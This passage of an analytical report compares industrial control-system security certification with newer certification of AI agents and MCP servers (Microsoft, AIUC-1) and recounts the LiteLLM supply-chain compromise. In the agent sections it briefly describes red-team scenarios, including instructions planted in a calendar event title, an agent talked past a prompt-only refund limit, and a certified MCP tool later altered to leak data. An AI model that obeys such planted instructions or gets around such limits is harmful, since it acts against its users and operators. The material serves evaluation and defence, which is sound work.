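| Tricon 10.3, Achilles Level 1 (2007) | Malformed and heavy traffic in six basic network protocols | Attackers loaded a program through an engineering protocol without authentication, then exploited firmware flaws (2017) | Yes, but it is unclear whether the attacked controller ran that version | No |
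| **Flaws reported by researchers** | | | | |
| Safety Manager R145.1 and R162.1, ISASecure EDSA Level 1 (2011 and 2019) | The same six protocols, security functions and the development process | No authentication in the engineering protocol, no check on control logic or firmware (2022) | Yes | Outside the robustness test, unclear for the functional assessment |
| Experion C300 R520, ISASecure CSA Level 2 (2022) | Security functions and the development process, including the manufacturer's own robustness tests | Crashes caused by messages in a proprietary protocol, a data leak, malicious firmware (2023) | Almost certainly, for at least one flaw | Probably, unless the scope excluded the protocol |
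| DeltaV 14.3 Feature Pack 1, ISASecure SSA Level 1 (2019) | A reference system with required firewalls and other protections | Several protocols without authentication (2022) | Probably | Unclear, because the certified system relied partly on firewalls |

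## Who paid for certification, who chose its scope, and who learned the results?

Manufacturers paid for the certificates, chose which products to submit and at which levels, and advertised the passing results. Plant owners created much of the demand by asking for certificates when they bought equipment, but they rarely learned what had failed or what the manufacturer had left out. A manufacturer could therefore leave a product's weakest protocol out of the certification without breaking any rules.

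### Wurldtech's conflicting roles

Wurldtech wrote the Achilles criteria, sold the test equipment and issued the certificates. *Certification and Evaluation*, a 2009 paper by Anderson and Fuloria on the economics of such schemes, quotes an advertisement in which the company urged plant owners to insist on certification, calling it "A NO cost effort". Owners paid nothing directly because the manufacturers paid for certification, although manufacturers could recover the money through their prices.

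Wurldtech had reasons to be both strict and lenient. Buyers would have ignored a certificate that every controller could get, and a hard test encouraged manufacturers to buy the test equipment and practise. But Wurldtech also depended on manufacturers that could go elsewhere. Mu Dynamics offered a competing certificate, MUSIC, and ABB obtained both certificates for one of its controllers. Forescout later listed shallow flaws in six certified products. Lenient testing may have let them through, but testing done in good faith could also have missed them.

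The manufacturer chose which of a controller's protocols Wurldtech tested, although Dale Peterson recommended submitting all of them. Some controllers might need a modified configuration file to pass. Wurldtech planned to publish a hash of any such file, so that a plant could confirm it had the tested settings if the manufacturer supplied the file.

Because Wurldtech kept failures private, a manufacturer could submit a weak product, find out what was wrong and repair it without losing sales or tipping off attackers. But a buyer could not tell a controller that had failed from one that nobody had submitted. Wurldtech could at least have published totals without names, to show how often the tests found faults.

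Under GE, the programme tested products made by GE's competitors, though they could avoid this conflict of interest by going to DEKRA or NRI Secure instead. Siemens employees tested the company's products in its own accredited laboratory. A Siemens manager said in Wurldtech's announcement that in-house testing would bring more secure products to market faster. This is plausible, since engineers can start repairing a fault as soon as they find it.

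### Why plant owners asked for certificates

Some plant owners had required Achilles testing in their purchasing before the certificate existed. They told Peterson they would demand Level 1 for most installations and perhaps Level 2 for the more critical ones.

The best-documented buyer is Shell. According to Control Global's *Wurldtech and Shell announce global cooperation for increased infrastructure protection* (2009), Shell began phasing Level 1 into its purchasing requirements and factory acceptance tests, the checks a buyer makes before accepting equipment. It started with controllers and planned to extend the requirement to operator screens and network equipment. Control Global also reported that BP already had a formal requirement.

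Control Design's *Wurldtech Security Technologies Announces 12th Industrial Control System to Be Achilles–Certified* (2009) reported that "many end users" required Level 1 certification, but named none. Wurldtech had an interest in making demand look strong, so it is hard to know how far this requirement spread beyond a few large oil companies.

Shell also bought the Achilles test equipment for its own laboratories. This may have mattered more than the purchasing rule, because an owner that runs the tests itself sees the failures as well as the passes and can test the firmware and settings it uses. Few plant owners could afford to do the same. However, Shell was not a neutral customer, because it had also agreed to develop security products with Wurldtech.

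A purchasing rule can raise standards well beyond the company that writes it. Manufacturers generally sell the same controller to many customers, so if Shell's rule made a manufacturer repair its protocol stack, a small waterworks that had never heard of Achilles got the repair too. By January 2009 six manufacturers had certified products, less than two years after Peterson judged that a typical controller would fail. Marco Ayala also describes repairs that certification prompted, although some of those manufacturers might have improved their products anyway.

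The rule could also discourage further testing. Shell asked for Level 1, which did not test the protocols that carry commands to machinery. Once a manufacturer had satisfied its largest customers, it had little commercial reason to pay for more tests. Peterson had advised owners to ask for Level 1 plus tests of the control protocols they used, but few of Siemens' customers seem to have insisted on both.

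### Who writes ISASecure's rules

ISASecure separated some of the roles that Wurldtech had combined. The ISA Security Compliance Institute writes the criteria, and accredited laboratories evaluate products and grant the certificates. Wurldtech became a supplier to the programme when ISASecure recognised Achilles as the first tool for its robustness test. The manufacturer still chooses its evaluator. ISASecure's *Secure and Certify Your Products to ISA/IEC 62443* invites manufacturers to select their "preferred certification body" from a list.

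The institute's founding members were two oil companies, Chevron and ExxonMobil, and four manufacturers: Honeywell, Invensys, Siemens and Yokogawa. Founding members committed to two years of funding, according to the announcement *ISA Security Compliance Institute seeks members* (2007), which also promoted the certificate as a "key differentiator" for products.

Companies still pay for a vote. ISASecure's *Membership Application* sets the current annual fees, and ISASecure describes the rights that come with them:

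| Type of member | Annual fee | Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic member | $60,000 | Sits on the governing board, which sets strategy and budgets, and votes on specifications |
| Technical member | $3,600 to $40,000, depending on revenue | Votes on specifications |
| Certification body | $7,500 | Votes on specifications |
| Government agency | $7,500 | Takes part in technical discussions but cannot vote |

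Members also get 40 percent off the registration fees for certificates, according to ISASecure's *Membership Prospectus*. If that applies to the $1,200 annual fee that Ristaino announced in 2019, it saves a manufacturer $480 a year per certificate. The vote is probably worth more. In the prospectus, Daniel Desruisseaux of Schneider Electric mentions the discount and "a voice in the development" of the specifications as benefits of membership.

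Manufacturers should help write the rules because they know their products best, but they also have reason to prefer tests they can pass. Anderson and Fuloria give the example of high-security locks. The American standards required a lock to resist picking for a certain time but did not mention another well-known covert method, which opened most of the locks on the market. Anderson and Fuloria write that the manufacturers had, in effect, written the standards and chosen threats they could handle.

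Plant owners also vote on ISASecure's rules, which gives some protection against the manufacturers' conflict of interest. The programme's supporters include Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell, and Kenny Mesker of Chevron describes it as a way for owners to ensure that manufacturers follow the standards in practice. The 2019 decision to drop the laboratory's robustness test saved money for manufacturers, who had votes on the rules. Ristaino also gave sound technical reasons for the decision, so the conflict of interest does not prove that it was wrong.

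The institute disclaims all liability for harm to people or property, and anyone who uses its specification assumes "all risks of such harm". A plant owner that relies on a certificate and suffers an accident would have to seek compensation from someone other than the institute.

### What buyers can see

ISASecure's *ISA/IEC 62443-4-2 Certified Components* lists each certified product with its version, its level, the edition of the rules and the date. In late 2026 the list has 97 entries, including some for successive versions of the same product. Sixty-six entries are at Level 1, 26 at Level 2, five at Level 3 and none at Level 4.

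The list is useful for checking whether an advertised product is certified, but it does not include products that failed or show which interfaces a manufacturer excluded from certification. For its newer certificates for industrial sites, ISASecure publishes the result only if the site's owner asks.

An announcement can easily omit that a certificate is at a low level. Dale Peterson criticised a press release about Honeywell's ISASecure certificates for not mentioning that they were at Level 1. He pointed out that the functional assessment did not require data integrity protections below Level 2, with one exception concerning firmware. Anyone who could reach a Level 1 controller over the network might therefore still be able to stop or change the process. This helps explain how Honeywell's Safety Manager could earn a Level 1 certificate with no authentication in its engineering protocol.

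Wetzels and colleagues found several products whose makers claimed security based on IEC 62443, sometimes up to level 3 or 4, without a certificate. Such a claim may be true, since a manufacturer can follow a standard without paying anyone to confirm it. But the claim costs almost nothing to make, and a hurried buyer could easily rank an unverified "level 4" above a certified level 1.

### When a certificate is a useful signal

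The economist George Akerlof explained why sellers of good products might want certificates. In his example, as Anderson and Fuloria retell it, a town has 100 used cars for sale. Half are reliable and worth $2,000, and half keep breaking down and are worth $1,000. Only the sellers know which are which. A buyer might offer the average, $1,500, but the owners of good cars will not sell at that price. Only the bad cars remain for sale, so the price falls towards $1,000.

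Buyers of controllers have the same problem. If they cannot tell a secure controller from an insecure one, they will not pay extra for security, and manufacturers that spend money on it will lose business to those that do not. A certificate can solve this only if it is cheaper for the maker of a secure controller to obtain than for the maker of an insecure one.

This condition failed for TRUSTe, a scheme that certified how websites treated their visitors. It was cheaper for dishonest operators to buy the certificate than to change their behaviour, and Benjamin Edelman found in 2006 that certified sites were more than twice as likely as random ones to be malicious.

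The Achilles test was easier to pass for manufacturers with robust protocol stacks. They could pass straight away, while manufacturers with fragile stacks had to repair them first. But adding authentication to the engineering protocol did not make the test easier, so the certificate gave buyers no information about authentication and gave manufacturers no reward for adding it.

It also matters who pays when security fails. Anderson and Fuloria argue that whoever guards a system will not work hard enough if someone else pays for its failures. Their main example is European banks, which used security claims about payment cards to push the cost of fraud onto customers and shops.

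Anderson and Fuloria were more optimistic about industrial certification because plant owners buy the equipment and also suffer if a saboteur stops production or injures someone. Owners also have the buying power and technical knowledge to demand a meaningful certificate. Anderson and Fuloria wanted owners to drive certification and to have a choice of certifiers. They also wanted evaluators to test whether people could use a product safely and to examine how its manufacturer handled vulnerability reports. They thought regulating the certifiers was very likely a bad idea. ABB, which makes controllers, funded Fuloria's research.

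This optimism was only partly justified. Large owners did create demand, but OT:ICEFALL found basic flaws in widely used products more than a decade later. Wanting secure equipment helps buyers little if they cannot see the scope of certification or the failures. The owner also does not bear the whole loss when a plant releases toxic gas or a city loses power, so even a well-informed owner may spend less on security than its neighbours would like. Anderson and Fuloria allowed that some future systems, such as smart electricity meters, might need more central control.

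### When the manufacturer chooses the laboratory

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, has a longer record than either industrial programme. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) explains that the manufacturer selects and pays a commercial laboratory, and a government body issues the certificate based on the laboratory's report. The government body also licenses the laboratories and can revoke a licence.

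The threat of losing their licences is supposed to stop laboratories from competing to be lenient. Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, and laboratories with high standards complained to them about losing business. A regulator may hesitate to punish a laboratory because doing so casts doubt on every certificate the laboratory has supported.

British banks went further and left the government body out. Their trade association, APACS, had commercial laboratories evaluate the terminals on which shoppers enter their PINs, then described the terminals as "Common Criteria evaluated", which few shoppers would have distinguished from "certified". Murdoch and colleagues found that several terminals were easy to tamper with. When they asked about one of them, they could not get the evaluation report or find out which laboratory had done the work, so nobody could hold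 the laboratory to account. Common Criteria certification would have required the report and the laboratory's name to be public.

An older approach avoided the conflict of interest by having the evaluator work for the side that would suffer from a flaw. The Ware Report, prepared for the US Department of Defense in 1970, recommended that experts working for the authority responsible for a computer system should inspect it. The National Security Agency later evaluated products for the government in this way. But according to Anderson and Fuloria, an evaluation often took two to three years, and certified products lagged well behind the rest of the market.

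### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether changing evaluators' incentives makes them more honest comes from pollution control. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions in three seasons each year and reports to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, much as a manufacturer chooses and pays a security laboratory.

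Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random.
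2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

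Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. Duflo and colleagues concluded that many auditors were not taking all the measurements they reported.

To measure the old system's accuracy, the researchers also had the colleges check some of the plants still audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. At those plants, 29 percent of the audit readings falsely showed that the plant was within the legal limit. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a spotless result. Such false reports were 80 percent less likely under the new rules.

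Firms that worked under both sets of rules in the same year reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the difference was not due to better auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from the regulator.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring an auditor business despite the repeat visits. Without those visits, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings.

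A certification programme could copy much of this by assigning laboratories at random, paying them from a common fund and having a second laboratory repeat some evaluations. Repetition would work best for robustness tests, because another laboratory can send the same traffic to the same firmware and compare the results. It would work less well for an open-ended search for flaws, because two skilled testers may find different ones without either being careless or dishonest. When ISASecure replaced laboratory robustness tests with audits, it therefore removed the part of its evaluation that a second laboratory could most easily have checked.

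Getting manufacturers to participate is a bigger obstacle. The law required Gujarat's plants to submit an audit, and the regulator could close those that refused. But a controller manufacturer that disliked its assigned laboratory could stop seeking certificates or move to a scheme that let it choose the laboratory. Randomly assigning laboratories would therefore need the backing of large buyers or the law.

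### What the Cyber Resilience Act changes

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, makes security a legal condition for selling most hardware and software that connects to a network or another device. It puts the main duties on manufacturers, wherever they are based. The act entered into force on 10 December 2024, and the adopted text sets two further dates that matter most to manufacturers:

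- **11 September 2026:** Manufacturers must start reporting vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. They have 24 hours to send an early warning to the authorities and 72 hours to send a fuller notification.
- **11 December 2027:** Products newly placed on the market must meet the act's security requirements. These include protection against unauthorised access, secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities.

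On this timetable, the reporting duties apply in December 2026 but the main security requirements are still a year away. A manufacturer that breaches either can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The risk of a fine gives it a reason to fix an insecure product even if no customer has noticed the problem.

The act lets manufacturers of most controllers, including ordinary PLCs, assess their own products and declare that they comply. The European Commission's 2022 proposal put PLCs and other industrial control equipment in categories with stricter assessment rules, but the final law removed them from those categories. Industrial firewalls are in a stricter category and need an outside assessment.

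ISASecure tells manufacturers that its certificates can demonstrate compliance with legal requirements. An ISASecure certificate may be useful evidence under the Cyber Resilience Act, but it does not replace the assessment and declaration that the act requires. Products are presumed to comply with the act if they meet officially recognised European standards or hold certificates from designated EU schemes, but ISASecure is a private programme.

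Failed tests can also remain private under the act. Manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting, but not those that a laboratory finds before a product goes on sale. Authorities can demand the manufacturer's technical documentation, including test reports, but a plant owner has no general right to see it.

Plants will also keep much of their existing equipment. The reporting duties cover older products, but the security requirements do not apply to a product placed on the market before 11 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies it after that date. A controller installed in 2026 with a service life of 15 years could run until 2041 without having to meet the security requirements.

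## What do today's certificates for AI agents and their tools examine?

Two certification programmes for agents and their tools are operating in late 2026. Microsoft certifies MCP servers before offering them to all users of its Copilot assistant. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, certifies agents under AIUC-1, a standard it wrote. In both programmes, someone other than the product's maker tests the product, a requirement that ISASecure dropped for robustness in 2019. NIST is working on standards for agents but doesn't offer a certificate.

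### How Microsoft certifies an MCP server

Microsoft already certified connectors, the components that link its business software to outside services, and it puts MCP servers through the same programme. Microsoft described the process in early 2026. The calendar server with its one tool, "list_events", would go through it roughly like this:

1. The publisher passes Microsoft's business verification and shows that it owns or controls the server. A programmer who wrote a server for another company's calendar could not submit it alone.
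2. The publisher submits a package with a formal description of every tool, the authentication settings, and a document explaining what the server does and its known limitations. It also gives Microsoft a test login.
3. Software checks that the description is well formed, the package is complete and intact, and the submission meets basic policies. The publisher has to fix any blocking problem before a person reviews the server.
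4. Microsoft's reviewers use the login to test each tool and compare its behaviour with the documentation. They would call "list_events" with a date and check that it returns that day's events. They also review security, compliance and the records the server keeps.
5. If the server uses AI itself or has tools that act on user data, Microsoft tries normal, unusual and adversarial scenarios. For example, a reviewer might ask for a colleague's private calendar or put an instruction in the title of an event. The publisher has to fix any unsafe behaviour.
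6. Microsoft makes the server available in its products and displays the publisher's name and the certification status.

Step 2 gives the reviewers a description of every tool and an account to try it with, so they don't need the reverse engineering that Forescout's researchers had to do.

The comparison in step 4 mostly tests whether a tool matches its publisher's documentation. A tool that deletes every event in a calendar would pass if the documentation described it accurately. That leaves the adversarial scenarios in step 5 to test whether someone could trick an agent into using it. Microsoft doesn't list those scenarios or state how many a server must pass, so a buyer cannot judge how demanding they are.

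Like Wurldtech's black-box testers, the reviewers can test only from outside. The required package does not include the server's source code, and the reviewers see only what the server does for the test account.

A publisher may choose to submit results from its own evaluations, which Microsoft says can speed up the review considerably. That is reasonable if the results help reviewers decide what to test. But if reviewers skip tests that the publisher has already run, the certificate depends more on the publisher's work than it seems to. Microsoft does not explain how reviewers use the results.

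Microsoft requires authentication but lets publishers choose among methods of quite different strength. It prefers OAuth 2.0, in which the server accepts temporary tokens that can be limited to particular permissions. It also accepts API keys, which are fixed secrets, and Basic Authentication, which sends a name and password with every request. If a whole company shares one key, the server cannot identify which employee's agent is calling. Certified servers can therefore differ a lot in how well they control access, and the buyer has to read each server's documentation to find out.

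Microsoft's description mentions no fee, and Microsoft does the evaluation itself, so a publisher can't choose a lenient laboratory. But Microsoft also sells Copilot, which is more attractive with more tools, so Microsoft is not a third party in the ISO/IEC sense of certification. The process is closer to an app store's review. Microsoft also has good reason to be careful, because a harmful server would hurt its own customers.

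#### Changes after certification

The publisher must resubmit the server after adding tools or making "significant changes". Microsoft doesn't define a significant change or give an expiry date for certificates in its description of the process. It monitors certified servers continuously and may act if it detects a security problem or a policy violation.

Monitoring is important because the publisher runs the server. A plant can keep a controller on certified firmware for years, but the publisher of a calendar server can replace its code overnight without the customer installing anything. A new version of "list_events" could also send a copy of each event to an advertiser while the tool's name, description and inputs stay the same. A customer's agent would call it as before. If the publisher did not resubmit the server, Microsoft would have to hear about the change from someone else or notice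 it through its own monitoring, which might be very hard to do from outside.

### What AIUC-1 requires of an agent

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in funding and a plan to develop insurance, audits and certification for companies that use agents (Fortune, 2025). It certifies the agent a customer buys, such as a coding assistant or a customer service system, whereas Microsoft certifies a tool that many agents might call.

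The 15 July 2026 edition of AIUC-1 has 51 active requirements, which cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* reproduces them in full. It was submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Under each requirement, the standard lists controls that a vendor "should" have and others that it "may" have. AIUC treats at least some of the "may" controls as supplemental and optional.

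Some whole requirements are also optional, including those for the vendor to flag high-risk outputs for human review and to give users ways to intervene, such as pausing or stopping the agent. An agent can earn the certificate without meeting either one, although many buyers would probably assume that a certified agent has a stop button.

AIUC illustrates the standard with an agent that might make an unauthorised refund or call the wrong payment tool. In outline, certification would deal with this risk as follows:

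1. The vendor restricts the agent to approved tools and limits the size or number of its transactions. It also records the agent's tool calls.
2. An auditor examines the configuration and the records.
3. A tester tries to make the agent issue an unauthorised refund, read restricted data or take a decision outside its job.
4. The report gives the criteria for passing, what the tester found, what the vendor fixed, the results of any retest and the risk that remains.
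5. The customer decides whether that risk is acceptable.

The third step addresses a weakness that OT:ICEFALL exposed in industrial evaluations, where an assessor could record that a security function existed without trying to bypass it. Suppose the vendor's only limit on refunds is a sentence in the model's instructions, "Never refund more than $100". An auditor with a checklist might record that a limit is present, but if a tester can talk the agent into refunding $5,000, nothing enforces that limit. The fault resembles the client-side password check in Siemens' WinCC OA.

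#### How the standard deals with MCP

The July 2026 edition mentions MCP under three requirements, on unauthorised actions, the agent's deployment environment and unsafe tool calls. The table separates the main "should" controls for these requirements from some of the "may" controls.

| Subject | "Should" | "May" |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of servers | Restrict the agent to approved services, including MCP servers, and raise an alert if it tries to go beyond them | Watch approved tools for unauthorised changes to their definitions |
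| Connections | Authenticate callers and encrypt the traffic | Check the inputs and outputs of MCP tool calls against their schemas |
| Tool calls | Authorise and validate calls, limit their rate and value, and log them | Require human approval for sensitive operations |

Most of the references to MCP are examples of how to meet a broader control, so a vendor may be able to meet the control another way. Related checks also differ in status. Checking a call's inputs before running it is an example under a "should", while the more specific check on MCP messages is a "may".

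Monitoring tool definitions probably belongs in the middle column. An approved server can later change its tool's description, which goes straight into the model's context. A list of approved servers doesn't protect against this, because the server is still on the list.

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The January 2026 revision clarified existing requirements and added controls for voice agents, according to *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing. Later editions also have requirements for coding agents, such as keeping passwords out of the code they write. Frequent revision suits a fast-changing field, but two agents certified six months apart may have met different requirements, so a buyer comparing them needs to know which edition each one met.

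#### Requirements that rest on other people's tests

Two requirements aim to prevent misuse of the agent for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "should" control for each is a set of test results from the developer of the underlying model, so the agent's vendor does not have to run the tests itself. This makes sense for a small company, which could hardly repeat a large laboratory's work on biological weapons. But the results describe the model, and the vendor may have added tools or instructions that make the agent more capable than the model was in those tests.

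The optional ("may") controls for these requirements include blocking malicious requests and monitoring for attempts at mass harm. The certificate alone does not show which of these controls the vendor has, so a buyer worried about misuse should ask.

### Who tests a certified agent, and how often

Under AIUC-1, an outside auditor examines the vendor's controls and AIUC tests the agent. AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate. Schellman, an American audit firm, was the first authorised auditor. BSI, a British company, advertises the certificate to its customers in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Sensiba, another audit firm, which has provisional accreditation, describes the auditor's job as reviewing the agent's production code, configuration and logs.

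Before testing an agent, AIUC helps the vendor close gaps in its policies and technical safeguards, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that contributed to the standard. AIUC then tests the agent against adversarial scenarios, including prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe tool calls. Finally, the auditor makes the full assessment. This process may well produce safer agents, but it also means that AIUC tests safeguards it helped to design, and its staff may overlook the same weakness twice.

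Cursor, which sells a widely used coding agent, has earned AIUC-1 certification. Moras reports in *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability* that Schellman audited the company's controls and that evaluators ran several thousand test scenarios in two rounds. The evaluators tried to get the agent to write insecure code, run unsafe commands and delete data. One of the safeguards they tested evaluates risky commands before they run.

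Moras, who works for Cursor, says only that the agent passed. He doesn't mention how many scenarios it failed in the first round or what Cursor changed before the second. Cursor offers the full report, which has the detailed results, through its customer security site, along with the scope of the certification. That is better than the page or two that buyers usually saw of an industrial certification.

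The evaluators tested Cursor's agent in "a representative enterprise configuration", but customers can write their own rules for the agent and add their own checks around its actions. A company that has turned off the review of risky commands, or connected a dozen of its own MCP servers, is using a configuration that the evaluators did not test. Emerson's DeltaV certificate had the same limitation, because it applied to a reference system with particular firewalls.

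To keep its AIUC-1 certificate, Cursor has to pass tests at least every three months and a full audit every year. This is stricter than Achilles, which tested a version once, and ISASecure, which lets a certified product receive any number of updates without another laboratory test.

In the three months between tests, the vendor may switch the agent to a new model, rewrite its instructions or add tools. AIUC-1 has the vendor test and approve such changes internally, with a named person responsible for each kind. An outside tester might not see the new version for weeks, and by then thousands of customers could be using it.

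| | Microsoft's MCP server certification | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What is certified | One MCP server and its listed tools | One agent, in a configuration that stands for typical use |
| What is tested | Each tool's behaviour, and adversarial scenarios for some servers | The vendor's controls and the agent's behaviour in adversarial scenarios |
| Who tests | Microsoft | An auditor examines the controls, and AIUC tests the agent |
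| Who pays | Microsoft does the evaluation and mentions no fee | The vendor |
| What buyers can see | The certification status and documentation based on the publisher's submission | The certificate, and a detailed report if the vendor provides it |
| When it is repeated | After new tools or significant changes | Tests every quarter and an audit every year |

AIUC-1 also asks vendors to limit the technical details they publish about their agents, including system configurations and performance figures, because attackers could use them. Another requirement asks vendors to restrict access to records of adversarial tests. These precautions are sensible, but they make it harder for outsiders to check a certificate the way Forescout checked the industrial ones. A customer can ask for the report, but an independent researcher may have no right to it.

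### Criticisms of AIUC-1

Lenny Zeltser, a security executive who has written about compliance certificates for many years, makes three criticisms of the AIUC-1 programme in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. He still considers an AIUC-1 report useful evidence.

Zeltser's first criticism is that the standard doesn't define an AI agent. Vendors can therefore decide what to call an agent, which products to submit, and which tools and data flows the evaluation covers. A vendor with five agents could certify the simplest and advertise the certificate beside all of them. He advises buyers to look for the exact agent, tools, model versions and data flows in the report. If it mentions only "the agent", the evaluation usually won't have covered what the buyer will use.

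AIUC's submission of July 2026 suggests that the company understands the problem. It proposes that the Financial Stability Board define an AI agent as software that pursues a goal set by someone else and can choose and carry out actions with some autonomy. It defines "agentic system" separately to include the tools, permissions, memory and human oversight around the agent. If AIUC wrote these definitions into its own standard, a vendor would find it harder to leave out an awkward tool, but could still choose which agent to certify.

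The second criticism is that the vendor picks its auditor, which gives the auditor an incentive to be lenient. The same incentive existed under the Common Criteria and in Gujarat's pollution audits, where clients could take their business elsewhere. Zeltser sees a closer precedent in SOC 2, a type of report in which an accounting firm assesses how a company protects its customers' data. Accounting firms have competed for that work by promising it would be "fast and easy".

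AIUC does the technical testing itself, so a lenient auditor could not help a weak agent pass the adversarial scenarios. A lenient auditor is a greater risk for requirements that a vendor can satisfy with documents, so Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society requirements.

AIUC also accredits AIUC-1's auditors itself, with no higher body to check them. By contrast, national bodies accredit the organisations that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants governs SOC 2.

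#### One company in several roles

Zeltser considers AIUC's commercial structure the most serious problem. AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the accompanying insurance. Zeltser cites another critic, Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step. Wurldtech combined similar roles, but AIUC can also earn from insurance, and every company with a certified agent is a potential policyholder.

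Zeltser compares this with credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies paid the agencies that rated them, and the arrangement contributed to inflated ratings.

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict. If AIUC certifies and insures a dangerous agent that then causes a loss, AIUC loses money. Rating agencies had no such stake in the bonds they rated, nor did Wurldtech in the controllers it certified, and ISASecure's institute disclaims all liability. An insurer also learns from claims. If several certified agents cause losses in the same way, AIUC has a reason to add a test for that failure. The industrial programmes had no similar source of information about failures in use.

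This is a serious argument, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. If another insurer carried most of the risk, much of the pressure on AIUC to certify carefully would have to come from that insurer, which could raise its prices or end the arrangement if claims were high. High claims would still hurt AIUC, but more slowly, and until then it would earn more by certifying more agents.

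Insurance also covers only some harms. A vendor can hold the certificate without buying a policy, and if its agent then fails, AIUC loses only reputation. Policies have limits and exclusions, and people who are not customers may never file a claim. An agent that leaks the private messages of a million people could do far more damage than any policy pays for. The incentive is probably strongest for frequent, measurable losses such as wrongful refunds and weakest for rare disasters.

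The founders' argument would be easier to assess if AIUC published how often agents fail its tests and how often certified agents lead to insurance claims. A low claims rate would support the argument, especially if insured agents without a certificate had a higher rate.

In its submission, AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". The warning applies to AIUC-1, because AIUC runs the technical tests for every certified agent. If those tests miss a kind of attack, all the certified agents may be vulnerable to it.

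### The LiteLLM compromise

Many AI companies have certificates for the organisation but not for the product. An attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 showed that customers may learn little from such a certificate about the software they install. LiteLLM is a gateway, a program through which a company's applications and agents send requests to many AI models. It is an attractive target because it often handles the keys to all of them.

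On 24 March, someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM's program on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes (LiteLLM, 2026). The company traced the problem to Trivy, a tool for finding security flaws, which attackers had compromised earlier. The company found no sign of tampering in the previous 20 versions, and an outside security firm reviewed that finding. On 30 March, it released a clean version from a rebuilt release system (LiteLLM, *Security Update*, 2026).

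TechInformed reported that LiteLLM's website at the time described the company as certified to SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. A Type 2 report covers how a company's controls worked over a period of months, while a Type 1 report covers their design at a single date. According to TechCrunch, the compliance company Delve had handled the certification work.

Delve was already under scrutiny. Four days before the attack, it had denied issuing "fake" SOC 2 reports in response to an anonymous online post. It said that independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that customers can bring their own auditor or use one from Delve's network. On the day of the attack, it offered customers free repeat audits. LiteLLM announced on 30 March, without naming Delve, that it would seek both certifications again.

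The evidence doesn't show that a bad certificate led to the hack. The attackers came in through a compromised tool that many careful companies used, and a thorough and honest auditor could have approved LiteLLM's controls a month earlier. But a better audit might have led the company to isolate its release system before the hack instead of after it.

SOC 2 and ISO 27001 deal with how a company manages security, so neither meant that anyone had examined the two malicious versions, which existed for less than an hour. A customer whose systems installed new versions automatically could have received the malware from a supplier with valid certificates.

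AIUC-1 might not have protected an agent's users from this either. Its supplier requirement focuses on the companies that provide the AI models, and scanning other software components for known vulnerabilities is an optional ("may") control. Such a scan would not have detected malware that nobody had yet reported.

#### Signed software and attestation

LiteLLM suffered a second compromise on 21 October. LiteLLM reports that this time its own release system "built, signed and published" a malicious version, despite the changes the company had made after March. Customers who used the private enterprise release were not affected. It is unclear whether the company had regained its certifications by then, so the attack is not evidence about them.

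The attack on LiteLLM shows a limit of digital signatures. A signature lets a customer confirm that software came from a particular publisher and that nobody has altered it since. OT:ICEFALL found that 78 percent of industrial products lacked this check on firmware, and adding it would have been a real improvement. But the malicious version of LiteLLM had a genuine signature, because the attackers got the company's release system to sign it.

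The same limit applies to attestation, which some people propose for tool servers. With attestation, a server uses cryptography to prove which software it is running. This could solve the calendar server problem, because a customer's agent could refuse to call a server whose code had changed since its evaluation. However, a server running the malicious version of LiteLLM could have proved that it was running the publisher's official release. Attestation could make a good certificate more precise, but it can't replace one, because it is useful only if someone has examined that exact version first.

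### Conformance tests and the MCP registry

Neither MCP's conformance tests, which are already in use, nor its official registry certifies that a server is secure.

The tests can only be as strict as the specification, which has become stricter since MCP's first version. The revision of 28 July 2026 is the largest since the protocol's launch, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now hosts MCP. *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate*, from Model Context Protocol, lists stronger authorisation rules among the changes. A test based on the new text can therefore catch some weaknesses that an older test would have missed. The revision also removed the opening message exchange between client and server, so an old result may not apply to software that uses the new version.

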